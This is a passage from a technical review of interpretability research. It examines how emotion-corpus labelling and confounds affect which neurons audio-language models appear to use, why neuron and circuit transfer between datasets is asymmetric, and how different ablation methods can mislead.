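| Raters per clip | 3, from a pool of 6 | 3 | 5 or more |
| What the raters had | Video and the preceding dialogue | Video | Sound only, one turn at a time |
| Labels on offer | Anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration, excited, neutral, other | Anger, sadness, joy, disgust, fear, surprise, neutral | Anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, contempt, neutral, other |
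| Winning label | Most votes, without a tie | At least two of three votes | Most votes, without a tie |
| Clips with no winner | 25% | Under 1% | 18% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Sound | A high-quality directional microphone for each actor | Television soundtrack | Podcasters' own equipment, after filtering for music and noise |

Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance:

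$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here $A$ is how often two raters give the same label and $C$ is how often they would do so by chance. Based on MELD's label frequencies, $C$ is about 0.28, so a kappa of 0.43 means that two raters agreed on about 59% of the clips. A new set of raters would therefore label many clips differently. Poria and colleagues compare their 0.43 with 0.4 for IEMOCAP, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the IEMOCAP figure leaves out the quarter of turns without a winning label and the two corpora offered different numbers of labels.

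The podcast clips are not a random sample of podcast speech. Most podcast speech is neutral, so Busso and colleagues used automatic emotion recognisers to find promising clips for the raters. Some of these recognisers were trained on IEMOCAP and other acted corpora. As a check, they collected one test set without this step. There, 46% of clips are neutral, compared with 30% in the whole corpus, and kappa is only 0.29. This selection probably favoured podcast clips that sound like acted emotion. If so, neurons may seem to transfer better between IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast than they would between IEMOCAP and ordinary podcasts.

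### The list of labels

The neuron study offered the model five emotions per corpus, with frustration as the fifth in IEMOCAP and surprise in the other two. Take an invented neuron with activation probabilities of 0.40 for anger, 0.38 for frustration, 0.20 for joy, 0.18 for sadness and 0.15 for neutral. Its scores for anger depend on the list:

| Label list | ConAct | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| With frustration | 0.02 | 0.138 |
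| Without frustration | 0.20 | 0.168 |
| With surprise instead (P = 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.164 |

Dropping the frustration label multiplies the ConAct score by ten, because ConAct uses only the two highest probabilities. The MAD score rises by only about a fifth, because a single label has a limited effect on the average.

On IEMOCAP, then, ConAct picks anger neurons that distinguish anger from frustration. On the other two corpora, the anger neurons only have to distinguish anger from joy, sadness, surprise and neutral speech. The lists could differ considerably even if the model processed all three corpora the same way.

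A drawback of MAD's stability is that the neuron also gets a score of 0.118 for frustration, so it could end up in both masks. Switching off either mask would then impair both emotions. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between the three corpora only with ConAct, so it's not known whether neurons chosen with MAD would carry over better.

Happiness has a similar problem. IEMOCAP labels excitement separately and has more excited clips than happy ones, while MELD's raters had only "joy". The neuron study seems to have left out the excited clips. Its three models correctly classified only 202 to 210 happy clips from IEMOCAP outside the test set. By Poria and colleagues' count, IEMOCAP has 648 happy turns, or roughly 1,700 with the excited ones. If the study had counted excited clips as happy, the models would have been right on only about 14% of the happy clips outside the test set, well below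 their usual accuracy. The happiness neurons from IEMOCAP therefore probably come from calmer speech than the joy neurons from MELD.

### Frustrated speech under other labels

The label list determines which probabilities the selector compares. It can also change the probabilities themselves, because raters who can't choose frustration have to put frustrated speech under another label. In MELD, the line "This guy fell asleep!" is labelled anger, though Poria and colleagues describe the speaker's face as both angry and frustrated. MSP-Podcast offers frustration only as a secondary emotion, and raters can choose as many of those as they like. Apart from the clips' main labels, frustration was among the three most common choices, so the podcasts evidently contain plenty of frustrated speech with some other main label.

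IEMOCAP's votes give a rough idea of where such speech would go. For turns whose winning label was frustration, 11% of the votes were for anger, 7% for neutral and 4% for sadness. The corpus has about 1,800 of these turns. Dividing them among the other labels in proportion to the votes would add about 700 to the 1,103 angry turns, so frustrated speech would make up about 40% of the enlarged anger class. The neuron's probability for anger would then be a mixture:

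$$P_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,P_{\text{anger}} + 0.4\,P_{\text{frustration}}$$

For the neuron above, this gives 0.39, almost the same as before. Adding frustrated turns to the sadness label raises the neuron's probability for that label to 0.22, so its ConAct margin is 0.17.

A second neuron could have the same values, except for a probability of 0.15 for frustration. With frustration in the list, its margin would be 0.20, so it would rank above the first neuron, whose margin is 0.02. After the relabelling, its probability for anger would be only 0.30 and its margin 0.10, so the first neuron would rank higher. Leaving frustration out therefore favours neurons for irritated speech in general over neurons specifically for anger.

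### How raters arrive at a label

The raters for IEMOCAP and MELD could see the speaker's face, but the audio-language models can't. Some clips may therefore be labeled "anger" because the speaker scowled, even though the voice sounds neutral. MSP-Podcast avoids this mismatch. *Multimodal Signal Processing (MSP) Conversation corpus* (Martinez-Lucas, Abdelwahab and Busso) points out that MSP-Podcast's raters judged each turn in isolation, so they also had less context than IEMOCAP's.

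What raters can see greatly affects the labels they choose. Before MELD, other raters had labelled much the same *Friends* dialogue from transcripts alone. MELD's raters could watch the video, and the number of angry lines in the training set rose from 524 to 1,109 and sad lines from 351 to 683, although the set was slightly smaller overall. The numbers of neutral and surprised lines hardly changed. Much of the increase in angry and sad lines presumably came from lines that the earlier raters had agreed were emotional without agreeing on the emotion.

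If some clips labelled angry do not sound angry, a neuron's probability for anger moves closer to its probability for neutral speech. When this affects all neurons to a similar degree, their margins shrink but their order stays much the same. The order changes when the mislabelled clips share some other feature. For example, if many were sarcastic, a neuron for sarcasm would move up the anger list.

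The voting rules also affect how mixed a class is. A MELD clip needs at least two of three votes to count as angry. An MSP-Podcast clip with five raters can count as angry with only two votes if the other three raters each chose a different label, even though most raters heard something other than anger.

Each rater's habits affect the labels more when there are few raters. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) reports six annotators for IEMOCAP and 12,913 for the training set of an earlier MSP-Podcast release. On average, each IEMOCAP rater judged half of the corpus, so one who is quick to hear frustration could noticeably change the labels. The contrast is smaller in practice, because 75 students provided two-thirds of the annotations in the final release of MSP-Podcast.

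In all three corpora the labels record what raters perceived. In many acted corpora they record what the actor intended. The two can differ considerably: when six of IEMOCAP's actors judged their own improvised turns, they chose the winning label 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the outside raters. (The outside raters had an advantage, because their own votes had decided the winner.)

This matters for the multilingual study, which chose neurons from eight corpora. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 emotion corpora, lists the source of the labels for six of them. The Bengali, Italian and Polish labels record the emotion the actor intended, while the Amharic, English and Mandarin labels record the emotion listeners perceived. So when neurons fail to carry over from Polish to English, both the language and the kind of label have changed.

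### Loudness, speakers and wording

A neuron can score highly for anger without having anything to do with anger. Suppose it responds only to loudness, and is active at 60% of the positions in loud speech and 10% of those in quiet speech. If a share $q_e$ of the speech with label $e$ is loud, its activation probability is

$$P^{(e)} = 0.1 + 0.5\,q_e$$

In an acted corpus, 80% of the angry speech might be loud, compared with 40% of the joyful speech, the next loudest. The neuron then has a probability of 0.50 for anger and 0.30 for joy, and its margin of 0.20 is as large as that of a real anger neuron. If only 50% of the angry speech on podcasts is loud, because people also express anger coldly, the margin falls to 0.05. The selector would probably choose the neuron on the first corpus and reject it on the second.

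The same reasoning applies to anything that accompanies a label in one corpus. IEMOCAP has only ten speakers, and the neuron study logged up to 200 clips per emotion, or about 20 per speaker. If one actor supplied 30% of the angry clips and 10% of the others, a neuron active at 90% of the positions in that actor's speech and nowhere else would have a margin of 0.18 for anger. This is unlikely in MSP-Podcast, where probably no single speaker supplies such a large share of the angry clips.

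Wording may be a bigger problem in IEMOCAP. Each pair of actors recorded its sessions twice, so that each actor could wear the motion-capture markers once. A line from one of the plays can therefore occur up to ten times, usually with a similar emotion. Neurons that respond to words in the angry lines would look like anger neurons. The improvised scenes also link topics to emotions. For example, talk of lost luggage comes mostly from the passenger who is supposed to be furious.

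In MELD, the words are often a better guide to the emotion than the voice. Poria and colleagues trained the same type of classifier once on the text and once on acoustic measurements. For joy, the F1 score was 50 with text and 13 with sound. For anger, the scores were closer, at 41 and 35. The acoustic measurements date from 2018, and a current model may pick up more emotion from the voice. Still, joy neurons found on MELD are more likely than anger neurons found there to be responding to words.

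To test how much words help, Zhang and colleagues in *VoxEmo* asked two models to transcribe each clip before naming the emotion. This improved Qwen2-Audio's results on six of seven corpora of natural speech but worsened them on 22 of 28 acted ones. In most of the acted corpora, the actors speak the same sentences in every emotion, so the words don't indicate which emotion is being expressed. Audio Flamingo 3 did worse with the transcript on all seven natural corpora, so models evidently differ in how well they use the words.

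Background sound could have similar effects. *Friends* has audience laughter on its soundtrack, and Poria and colleagues don't describe removing it. If the laughter accompanies joyful lines more often than angry or sad ones, a neuron that responds to laughter could be mistaken for a joy neuron. Such a neuron would respond less often in MSP-Podcast. Its creators dropped clips that were too noisy or had music for more than half their length, and the transcripts mark laughter only 78 times. The real number is probably higher, since the transcribers' main task was to write down words.

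A difference that affects a whole corpus equally can still change ConAct and MAD scores, even though both compare emotions only within one corpus. The scores would stay the same if a poor microphone lowered all of a neuron's activation probabilities by 0.05. But a microphone changes the neuron's input, and the activation probability is only how often that input is above zero. Suppose the input follows a bell curve and is positive at 40% of the positions in angry speech and 20% of those in the next-highest emotion. Lowering the input by one standard deviation everywhere reduces these to 10.5% and 3.3%, and the margin falls from 0.20 to 0.07. Other neurons' margins would shrink less or even grow, so the ranking could change even though the microphone has no connection with any emotion.

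Clip length also affects the scores, because the activation probability pools all token positions. A ten-second clip counts about three times as much as a three-second clip. In MELD, 42% of the utterances have fewer than five words, so the longer ones have a disproportionate influence.

### Logging only the correct answers

The selectors use only clips that the model classified correctly, which can strengthen a misleading cue. Take the loudness neuron again, in a podcast corpus where half of the angry clips are loud. If the model recognises anger in 80% of the loud clips and 20% of the quiet ones, then 80% of the angry clips in the log are loud:

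$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

When 40% of the joyful clips in the log are still loud, the neuron's margin rises from 0.05 back to 0.20, so the selector would choose it on the podcasts as well.

In each corpus, the log keeps the clips that contain the cues the model already relies on, which makes the corpora look more alike than they are. This may help explain why masks carry over from one corpus to another. The neurons can still be important for the model's answers, but the scores give little information about the angry speech that the model fails to recognize.

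The missing share can be large. Outside the test set, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B correctly classified 228 sad clips from MELD, and Audio Flamingo 3 correctly classified 404. If the study used the whole corpus, these are about 28% and 50% of the available sad clips. The two models' sadness neurons were therefore chosen using partly different speech from the same corpus.

The label list also affects the log. When frustration is an option, the model will label some angry clips as frustrated, and these clips drop out of the log. The angry clips left in the IEMOCAP log are then the more clear-cut ones.

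Zhang and colleagues note that Audio Flamingo 3's training data include IEMOCAP and MELD. The model may therefore have memorized some of its correct answers on these corpora. However, switching off its emotion neurons had about the same effect on all three corpora, so there is no sign that memorization distorted the result.

### What emotion recognisers lose on a new corpus

Researchers have long trained emotion recognisers on one corpus and tested them on another. If different label lists were the main problem, the losses should largely disappear when both corpora use the same list, but they don't. *SpEmoC* (2026) compares three video datasets that all have MELD's seven labels. Besides MELD, they are CAER, which also consists of television clips, and the new SpEmoC dataset. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the seven emotions:

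| Trained on | Tested on MELD | Tested on CAER | Tested on SpEmoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 38.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| CAER | 21.2 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| SpEmoC | 26.6 | 17.1 | 52.7 |

On MELD, a recogniser trained on SpEmoC scores 31% lower than one trained on MELD. On SpEmoC, the recogniser trained on MELD scores 60% lower than the one trained on SpEmoC. On CAER, however, recognisers trained on the other datasets do better than the one trained on CAER.

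Part of the loss comes from how common each emotion is in the training data. MELD's training set has only 268 fearful lines, and the MELD recogniser's F1 score for fear on SpEmoC is 0.6, compared with 40.4 for the native one. Joy is common in MELD, but the MELD recogniser still scores more than a third lower than the native one (48.3 compared with 75.3), even though the datasets share the label. The recordings, the speakers or the raters' use of the word "joy" must account for some of that loss, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. The recognisers also use information other than sound.

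*M4SER* (2025) uses the same four labels for IEMOCAP and MELD: anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. Its recogniser, trained on MELD, averaged 75.9% accuracy across the four emotions in IEMOCAP, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers' reimplementation of an earlier method reached 33.9%. The 42-point difference shows that the loss in transfer depends on the recogniser as well as the corpora. The researchers used 30% of IEMOCAP for tuning, which helped both results.

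In the other direction, from IEMOCAP to MELD, the earlier method classified only 17.0% of the clips correctly. About 57% of MELD's clips with these four labels are neutral, so the method recognised at most about 30% of the neutral ones. The boundary it learned between neutral and emotional speech on IEMOCAP evidently does not fit MELD, which is taken from a sitcom. Neutral was also the least reliable category when Zhao and colleagues switched off emotion neurons on a new corpus.

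The two main test sets of MSP-Podcast come closer to isolating a single cause. They share a label list, a rating procedure and a type of recording, and differ mainly in whether emotion recognisers helped to select the clips. The best baseline recogniser averaged an F1 score of 0.297 on the usual set and 0.206 on the set chosen without recognisers. Its score for judging how positive or negative the speech sounds fell from 0.722 to 0.549. The way researchers select clips can therefore lower the F1 score by about 30% even within one corpus, although some of that drop is due to rarer emotions and less consistent labels.

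Natural speech is harder even for a recogniser that has trained on it, so low scores on natural speech are not always a sign of poor transfer. After fine-tuning on each corpus's own training data, Qwen2-Audio averaged an F1 score of 66.0 on the acted corpora in *VoxEmo* and 40.1 on the natural ones.

None of these results separates the loss due to labels from the loss due to acoustics. The cross-corpus part of *VoxEmo*, which includes all three corpora from the neuron study, changes the label list, the recording conditions and the source of the labels at the same time. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake speech, has the same problem with ESD, the acted corpus from the speech-generation study, which differs from MSP-Podcast in speakers, recording conditions and wording as well as in being acted.

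Recognisers' losses are also an imperfect guide to neurons, because unequal label frequencies cause some of these losses but have little effect on activation probabilities.

### Changing one cause at a time

The neuron studies of emotion recognition name labels, acoustics and speaking style as causes of uneven transfer, but they haven't varied these factors one at a time. The speech-generation study came closest to this by testing on two new speakers and selecting neurons a second time using human judges.

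Existing data would allow cleaner tests for recognition. One could measure the direct effect of the label list by leaving frustration out of the IEMOCAP activation probabilities and recomputing the ConAct scores. The model would need to be rerun only to measure how the options in the prompt change which clips it gets right.

One could measure the effect of voting rules using the individual ratings that come with MSP-Podcast. Requiring a label to get a majority of the votes, rather than just the most votes, would change which clips count as angry but not the recordings themselves.

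Busso and colleagues mention a noisy version of an early MSP-Podcast release that could be used to test whether acoustics change which neurons are chosen. Their co-author Seong-Gyun Leem and others made it by playing the clips and radio noise in a sound booth and recording the result. The speakers, words and labels are the same as in the original, so any difference in the chosen neurons beyond the usual sampling variation would be due to the change in sound.

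Speaking style is harder to isolate. The scripted and improvised parts of IEMOCAP share actors, microphones and a pool of raters, so comparing the neurons chosen on each part would control for those factors. But the parts also differ in their words and in the reliability of their labels, with a kappa of 0.20 for the scripted part and 0.34 for the improvised one.

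## Why transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other

Neurons often carry over better in one direction between two datasets than in the other. A hallucination detector built on TriviaQA has an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, while one built on BioASQ has an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA. For some pairs of speech corpora, the emotion masks transfer well only one way. Differences in recordings and speaking style, such as those between acted and podcast speech, can explain why neurons carry over only in part, but not why they carry over better in one direction, because the difference between two datasets is the same in both directions.

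### Four possible causes

Transfer may be stronger in one direction because one dataset is more varied than the other. Suppose neuron X has a true margin of 0.10 for anger and gains another 0.20 from an accidental feature of a narrow dataset, such as one actor's voice. Neuron Y has a true margin of 0.18 and gains nothing from that feature. On the narrow dataset, X scores 0.30 and ranks above Y. If the feature affects only a tenth of a more varied dataset, X scores 0.12 there and ranks below Y. Neurons selected on the varied dataset should then work on the narrow one, while many selected on the narrow dataset should fail on the varied one. Those neurons should still score well on more data from the narrow source, because the accidental feature is present there.

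The chosen sets may also differ in size, so that the larger one contains most of the smaller one. If one corpus gives 2,000 anger neurons, another gives 1,000, and 900 are in both sets, the larger set contains 90% of the smaller, but the smaller contains only 45% of the larger. Switching off the larger set therefore does nearly everything that switching off the smaller one does, but the reverse isn't true. The Jaccard overlap is 900/2,100, or 0.43, in both directions, so it can't be used to detect this asymmetry. Two sets of equal size contain the same share of each other, so an asymmetry that comes from size should disappear when the sizes match.

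A third possibility is that the model's accuracy on the target dataset is low to begin with, so it can't fall much further. Every mask should then cause only a small drop there, including the target's own.

Small or noisy samples could also produce poor rankings. If so, fresh samples from the same source should yield different neurons, the neurons should work poorly even on new data from that source, and more data should help.

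Variety, set size and noise affect how good a dataset is as a source, while the starting accuracy affects how it behaves as a target. A rough model of the effect that neurons from dataset A have on dataset B is

$$E_{A\to B} = s_A + t_B + m_{AB}$$

where $s_A$ is how well A's neurons work in general, $t_B$ is how strongly B responds to neurons from anywhere, and $m_{AB}$ is how well the two datasets suit each other. If $m$ is the same in both directions, the asymmetry is

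$$E_{A\to B} - E_{B\to A} = (s_A - s_B) + (t_B - t_A)$$

We can separate these terms by using a third dataset, such as NQ-Open for TriviaQA and BioASQ. The two transfers between A and B aren't enough on their own. The TriviaQA detector scores 0.075 higher on NQ-Open than the BioASQ detector does, so TriviaQA is the better source. The NQ-Open detector scores 0.125 higher on BioASQ than on TriviaQA, so BioASQ is the easier target. Together, these differences account for 0.200 of the 0.242 asymmetry, and most of that comes from the target.

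TriviaQA's advantage as a source may come from the variety of its questions, since general trivia is presumably more varied than purely biomedical questions, though Cavus and colleagues didn't measure variety. The BioASQ detector is the best on its own data and the worst elsewhere, as one would expect from a narrow source. The number of neurons selected and noise in the selection explain the advantage poorly, because the two datasets gave similar numbers of neurons (nine for TriviaQA and eight for BioASQ) and BioASQ gave the most repeatable selection.

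Set size can't explain the one-sided transfer of emotion masks, because Zhao and colleagues gave every mask 0.5% of the neurons. A shortage of clips also seems unlikely to be the cause. In their multilingual study, they also found asymmetric transfer when they left out one language at a time, and there, adding more recordings in a single language soon stopped yielding more transferable neurons.

### Raw and relative transfer

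Suppose a mask from dataset A costs B 6 points where B's own mask costs 12, and a mask from B costs A 6 points where A's own mask costs 8. The raw effects are equal. Relative transfer compares each one with the effect of the target's own mask:

$$R_{A\to B} = \frac{E_{A\to B}}{E_{B\to B}}$$

This gives 6/12, or 50%, from A to B and 6/8, or 75%, from B to A. These numbers could arise if the model starts at 60% accuracy on B and 40% on A, and each dataset's own mask removes a fifth of the correct answers, which is 12 points on B and 8 on A. Because B has more accuracy to lose, the raw drop doesn't show how much weaker A's mask is on B than B's own mask.

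*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses the same idea for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model. It divides a circuit's score on another task by the score of that task's own circuit. Dividing by the starting accuracy would be a poorer correction. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B starts at about the same accuracy on MELD and MSP-Podcast, but applying each corpus's own masks lowers accuracy far more on MELD than on MSP-Podcast.

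On real data, measuring transfer relative to the target's own detector can change which direction looks stronger. The NQ-Open detector's AUROC on BioASQ is 0.309 above the chance level of 0.5, while the BioASQ detector's AUROC on NQ-Open is 0.146 above chance, so transfer looks twice as strong from NQ-Open to BioASQ. Relative to what each target's own detector achieves above chance, the figures are 66% from NQ-Open to BioASQ and 72% in reverse, which makes the reverse direction slightly stronger. The asymmetry between TriviaQA and BioASQ remains on the relative measure, with 78% from TriviaQA to BioASQ and 41% in reverse.

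The ratio is unreliable when the target's own effect is small or uncertain. Cavus and colleagues' detector for NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.702 on its own data in one run and 0.628 in another. With the lower value, relative transfer from BioASQ to NQ-Open is 114% instead of 72%. The weakest own-domain detector that Vaddi and Vaddi report, for Llama-3.1-8B on code, has an AUROC of 0.542. A transferred detector with an AUROC of 0.56 would therefore have a relative transfer of 143%.

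Studies should therefore report both raw and relative transfer, along with the effect of the target's own neurons. Raw transfer shows how much the model's answers will change, while relative transfer shows how much of the achievable effect the transferred neurons produce. For interventions, both measures should use the self-cross gap.

### Circuits found on rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined an asymmetry of this kind in detail in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied circuits rather than single neurons. These circuits are made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and each MLP block counts as one component although it contains thousands of neurons.

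The main task is copying. The model receives five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. All the words in a sequence come from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training data. The researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length. The copying rule is the same in every band.

To find a circuit, an algorithm called ACDC goes through the connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on connection $e$ with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated five. It removes the connection from the current circuit $C$ if

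$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{C\setminus\{e\}}\big) < \tau$$

that is, if the circuit's predictions without it stay within a distance $\tau$ of the full model's. The threshold is fixed for each model, so the number of surviving connections can vary between bands. The researchers repeated this on three samples from each band and from a mixture of bands, in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

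The table groups the two lower bands as rare words and the two upper bands as common words. The accuracies are published averages, and the size differences and relative transfer are derived from other published averages.

| Model | Size of rare-word circuits compared with common-word ones | Rare to common | Common to rare | Relative transfer (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | −6% | 43.1% | 29.3% | 89% / 99% |
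| Pythia-160m | +7% | 91.8% | 86.1% | 98% / 96% |
| Pythia-410m | +16% | 96.5% | 91.7% | 100% / 95% |
| Pythia-1b | +6% | 92.5% | 83.4% | 99% / 91% |
| Pythia-1.4b | +21% | 92.1% | 71.7% | 102% / 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rare words reach 92.1% on common words, while circuits found on common words reach only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues' first explanation is that rare-word circuits are larger. In the four larger models, these circuits have more connections than the common-word circuits and include most of the connections in them. Sampling is a less likely cause, because the frequency bands had equally large word pools and ACDC used the same number of examples for each.

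Circuit size doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. In Pythia-70m the rare-word circuits are smaller, yet they still do better by 13.8 points, probably because the full model copies only 30% of the words in the lowest band correctly, compared with 67% in the highest. Relative transfer in this model is stronger from common to rare words. Pythia-410m has the second-largest size difference but the smallest asymmetry. When the researchers varied the threshold for the mixed-band circuit, changing the number of connections by up to about a factor of two either way, its accuracy on the single bands relative to the mixture changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. Which connections a circuit includes probably matters more than how many it has.

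The pattern also did not hold on a second task, subject-verb agreement. Given "The curtains near the scaffold", the model must prefer "are" to "is". The circuits for common nouns transferred better in four of the five models, by 1.9 to 10.2 points. The circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in Pythia-160m they were smaller, with 92 connections compared to 109. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry in copying comes from the size of those circuits and isn't a general effect of word frequency.

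### Why the circuits are probably not specialised

The paper uses the term "phantom specialization" for different circuits with one-sided transfer. This pattern looks like evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms, and the paper first interprets it that way but later withdraws the interpretation.

One reason is that repeated runs on the same band differ almost as much as runs on different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard overlap is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Still, a circuit from one sample of a band performs as well on another sample of that band as on its own. Accuracy drops when only the connections common to all five conditions are kept. In all the models except the smallest, keeping the connections that appear in at least three conditions recovers about 99% of that loss.

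The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands. This test is especially useful because it uses the full model and doesn't depend on what ACDC selects.

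Another test is weaker than it looks. The researchers started with the core common to all five conditions and added connections they describe as specific to one band. These connections helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. But in every model, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added connections therefore seem to include everything outside the core, and other bands share many of them.

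A negative result would mean little if these methods could not detect specialisation. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of them, separate tests confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for one rule scored 99.9% on that rule but 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%.

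In the copying task, a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the circuit's own band. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed signals to zero instead of taking them from a corrupted prompt, but this also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

In Pythia-1.4b the average advantage is 2.3 points despite an asymmetry of 20, because differences in opposite directions mostly cancel. The circuits for the most common words score 14.4 points lower on other conditions than on their own, while those for the rarest score 11.4 points higher. In the formula above, averaging over all the circuits removes $s$ and $t$ and leaves only the extra benefit of matching source and target. A strong asymmetry can therefore occur with very little specialisation. The common-word circuits may be less complete versions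 of the same mechanism.

For emotion neurons, too, different neuron lists and one-sided transfer don't establish that a model recognises acted and natural anger by different mechanisms. But the circuit study can't show whether the mechanisms differ, because it doesn't examine specialisation inside an MLP block. It also tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, whereas deactivating neurons tests whether they are necessary. Adding connections to a circuit usually preserves more of the model, while adding neurons to a mask removes more of it and can impair how the model handles other concepts.

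### Comparisons that would separate the causes

To test for an effect of set size, researchers can cut both sets to the same number of neurons and repeat the transfer in both directions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits this way, keeping 5% of the connections in each. Of 136 pairs of task variants, seven failed to transfer in both directions. Sets of equal size can still differ in strength. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* instead takes the smallest circuit it found that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task. For emotion masks, researchers could similarly choose sizes that give the same self-cross gap on each source corpus.

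Matching the baselines requires test sets on which the unmodified model is equally accurate, such as 100 correctly classified and 100 misclassified clips per emotion from each corpus, using only the labels the corpora share. If the asymmetry disappears, the original difference in accuracy probably caused it. If the asymmetry remains, the model may still be closer to changing its answer on one corpus than on the other, so relative transfer is worth reporting here too.

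Sampling the source repeatedly shows whether the asymmetry is larger than the variation from one selection to the next. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three repeats, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Each repeat should use the same number of clips from each corpus. If noisy rankings are the cause, the asymmetry should shrink as the samples grow.

Testing the effect of variety requires a different comparison, with the number of clips held fixed. One could choose anger neurons twice using MSP-Podcast, first with 200 clips from ten speakers and then with 200 clips from 200 speakers. If variety matters, the second set of neurons should carry over better to IEMOCAP.

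## Telling spurious neurons from neurons that carry the concept

A neuron's effect can carry over to new data and still have little to do with the concept. Yavuz found twelve neurons using questions about capital cities. Zeroing them hurt the model's performance on new questions almost as much as on the original ones, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Those values are typically about 2.5 in size and deviate from their average by only about 0.12, so the neurons add nearly the same thing whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm.

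The neurons passed other checks too. Their separate effects added up almost perfectly to the effect of the group, and one neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all 20 questions. The selection method probably favoured these neurons. Yavuz looked for neurons whose zeroing hurt the answer most, and zeroing makes the biggest change to neurons with large values, whether or not those values vary.

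### Why zeroing and averaging can disagree

Write a neuron's activation on input $i$ as $\mu + d_i$, where $\mu$ is its average and $d_i$ its deviation on that input. If the neuron adds to the answer's score in proportion to its activation, with weight $w$, three common interventions remove different amounts:

| Intervention | Amount removed from the score |
|---|---|
| Set the neuron to zero | $w(\mu + d_i)$ |
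| Replace its value with its average | $w\,d_i$ |
| Replace its value with that from input $j$ | $w(d_i - d_j)$ |

For Yavuz's neurons, setting activations to zero removes about twenty times as much as setting them to their average, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is close to zero, the two methods have nearly the same effect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them on units that respond to grammatical agreement. The accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or more in five models whose average activations are close to zero, and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero.

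Zeroing is not always misleading. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested zeroing, averaging and replacement with values from altered inputs on a 32-billion-parameter model. With all three methods, removing the neurons for one domain of tasks hurt performance in that domain more than removing the neurons for other domains did.

The formula leaves out a second kind of damage, which Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) point out in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. An unusual replacement value also acts as noise for the later layers. They overwrote a random half of the neurons in the attention heads of OPT 1.3B, which normally predicts 55% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 42% with zeros or averages, but to 26–30% with values from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text. Replacement values are a fair test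 only if they come from similar inputs, as Yavuz's did.

The difference matters for the emotion neurons, which Zhao and colleagues set to zero. Suppose a group of anger neurons adds 0.5 to the model's score for "anger" on angry clips and 0.3 on all others. Zeroing the group removes both the 0.3 added on every clip and the extra 0.2 that separates angry speech from the rest. Averaging over five equally common emotions sets the contribution to 0.34 on every clip, which removes the difference of 0.2 but keeps the average contribution the same. Accuracy on anger could fall either way, but only a fall after averaging would show that the model needs these neurons to tell angry speech apart.

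### Neurons for a single question

Yavuz's second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 10 or 11 of the questions well enough for them to be included. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their values with the values they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

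The models then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Random neurons never caused this. An effect of 1 is just enough to erase the model's margin for the right answer, and the chosen neurons had a median effect of between 1.5 and 1.9. On other two-step questions, the same neurons had a median effect of only 0.09 to 0.18.

These neurons transfer far less than the capital-city neurons, but they are better candidates for carrying content. How much transfer to expect depends on what the neurons are claimed to represent. Anger neurons should work on any angry speech, but neurons for The Lion King should not affect the answer to a question about Madrid. The Lion King neurons should still work when the original question is rephrased, and they did. The effects of different subsets of the twelve neurons on the original question had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with their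 effects on the rephrased question.

The content explains only part of the effect. Overwriting the neurons with values from a different two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case, so some of the effect comes from disruption that doesn't depend on Simba.

Yavuz tested all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of the twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's margin was small and in 4 of the 13 where it was large, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. A published group of neurons may therefore be one of several that could change the answer, much as the L1 classifier's choice among correlated hallucination neurons is partly arbitrary.

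Both studies are small. Yavuz drew only one random group per question and intervened only at the last position of the prompt.

### What each control rules out

The controls exclude different explanations, and a spurious neuron can pass several of them.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers | Any intervention of this size does the same damage | A constant signal that the model needs |
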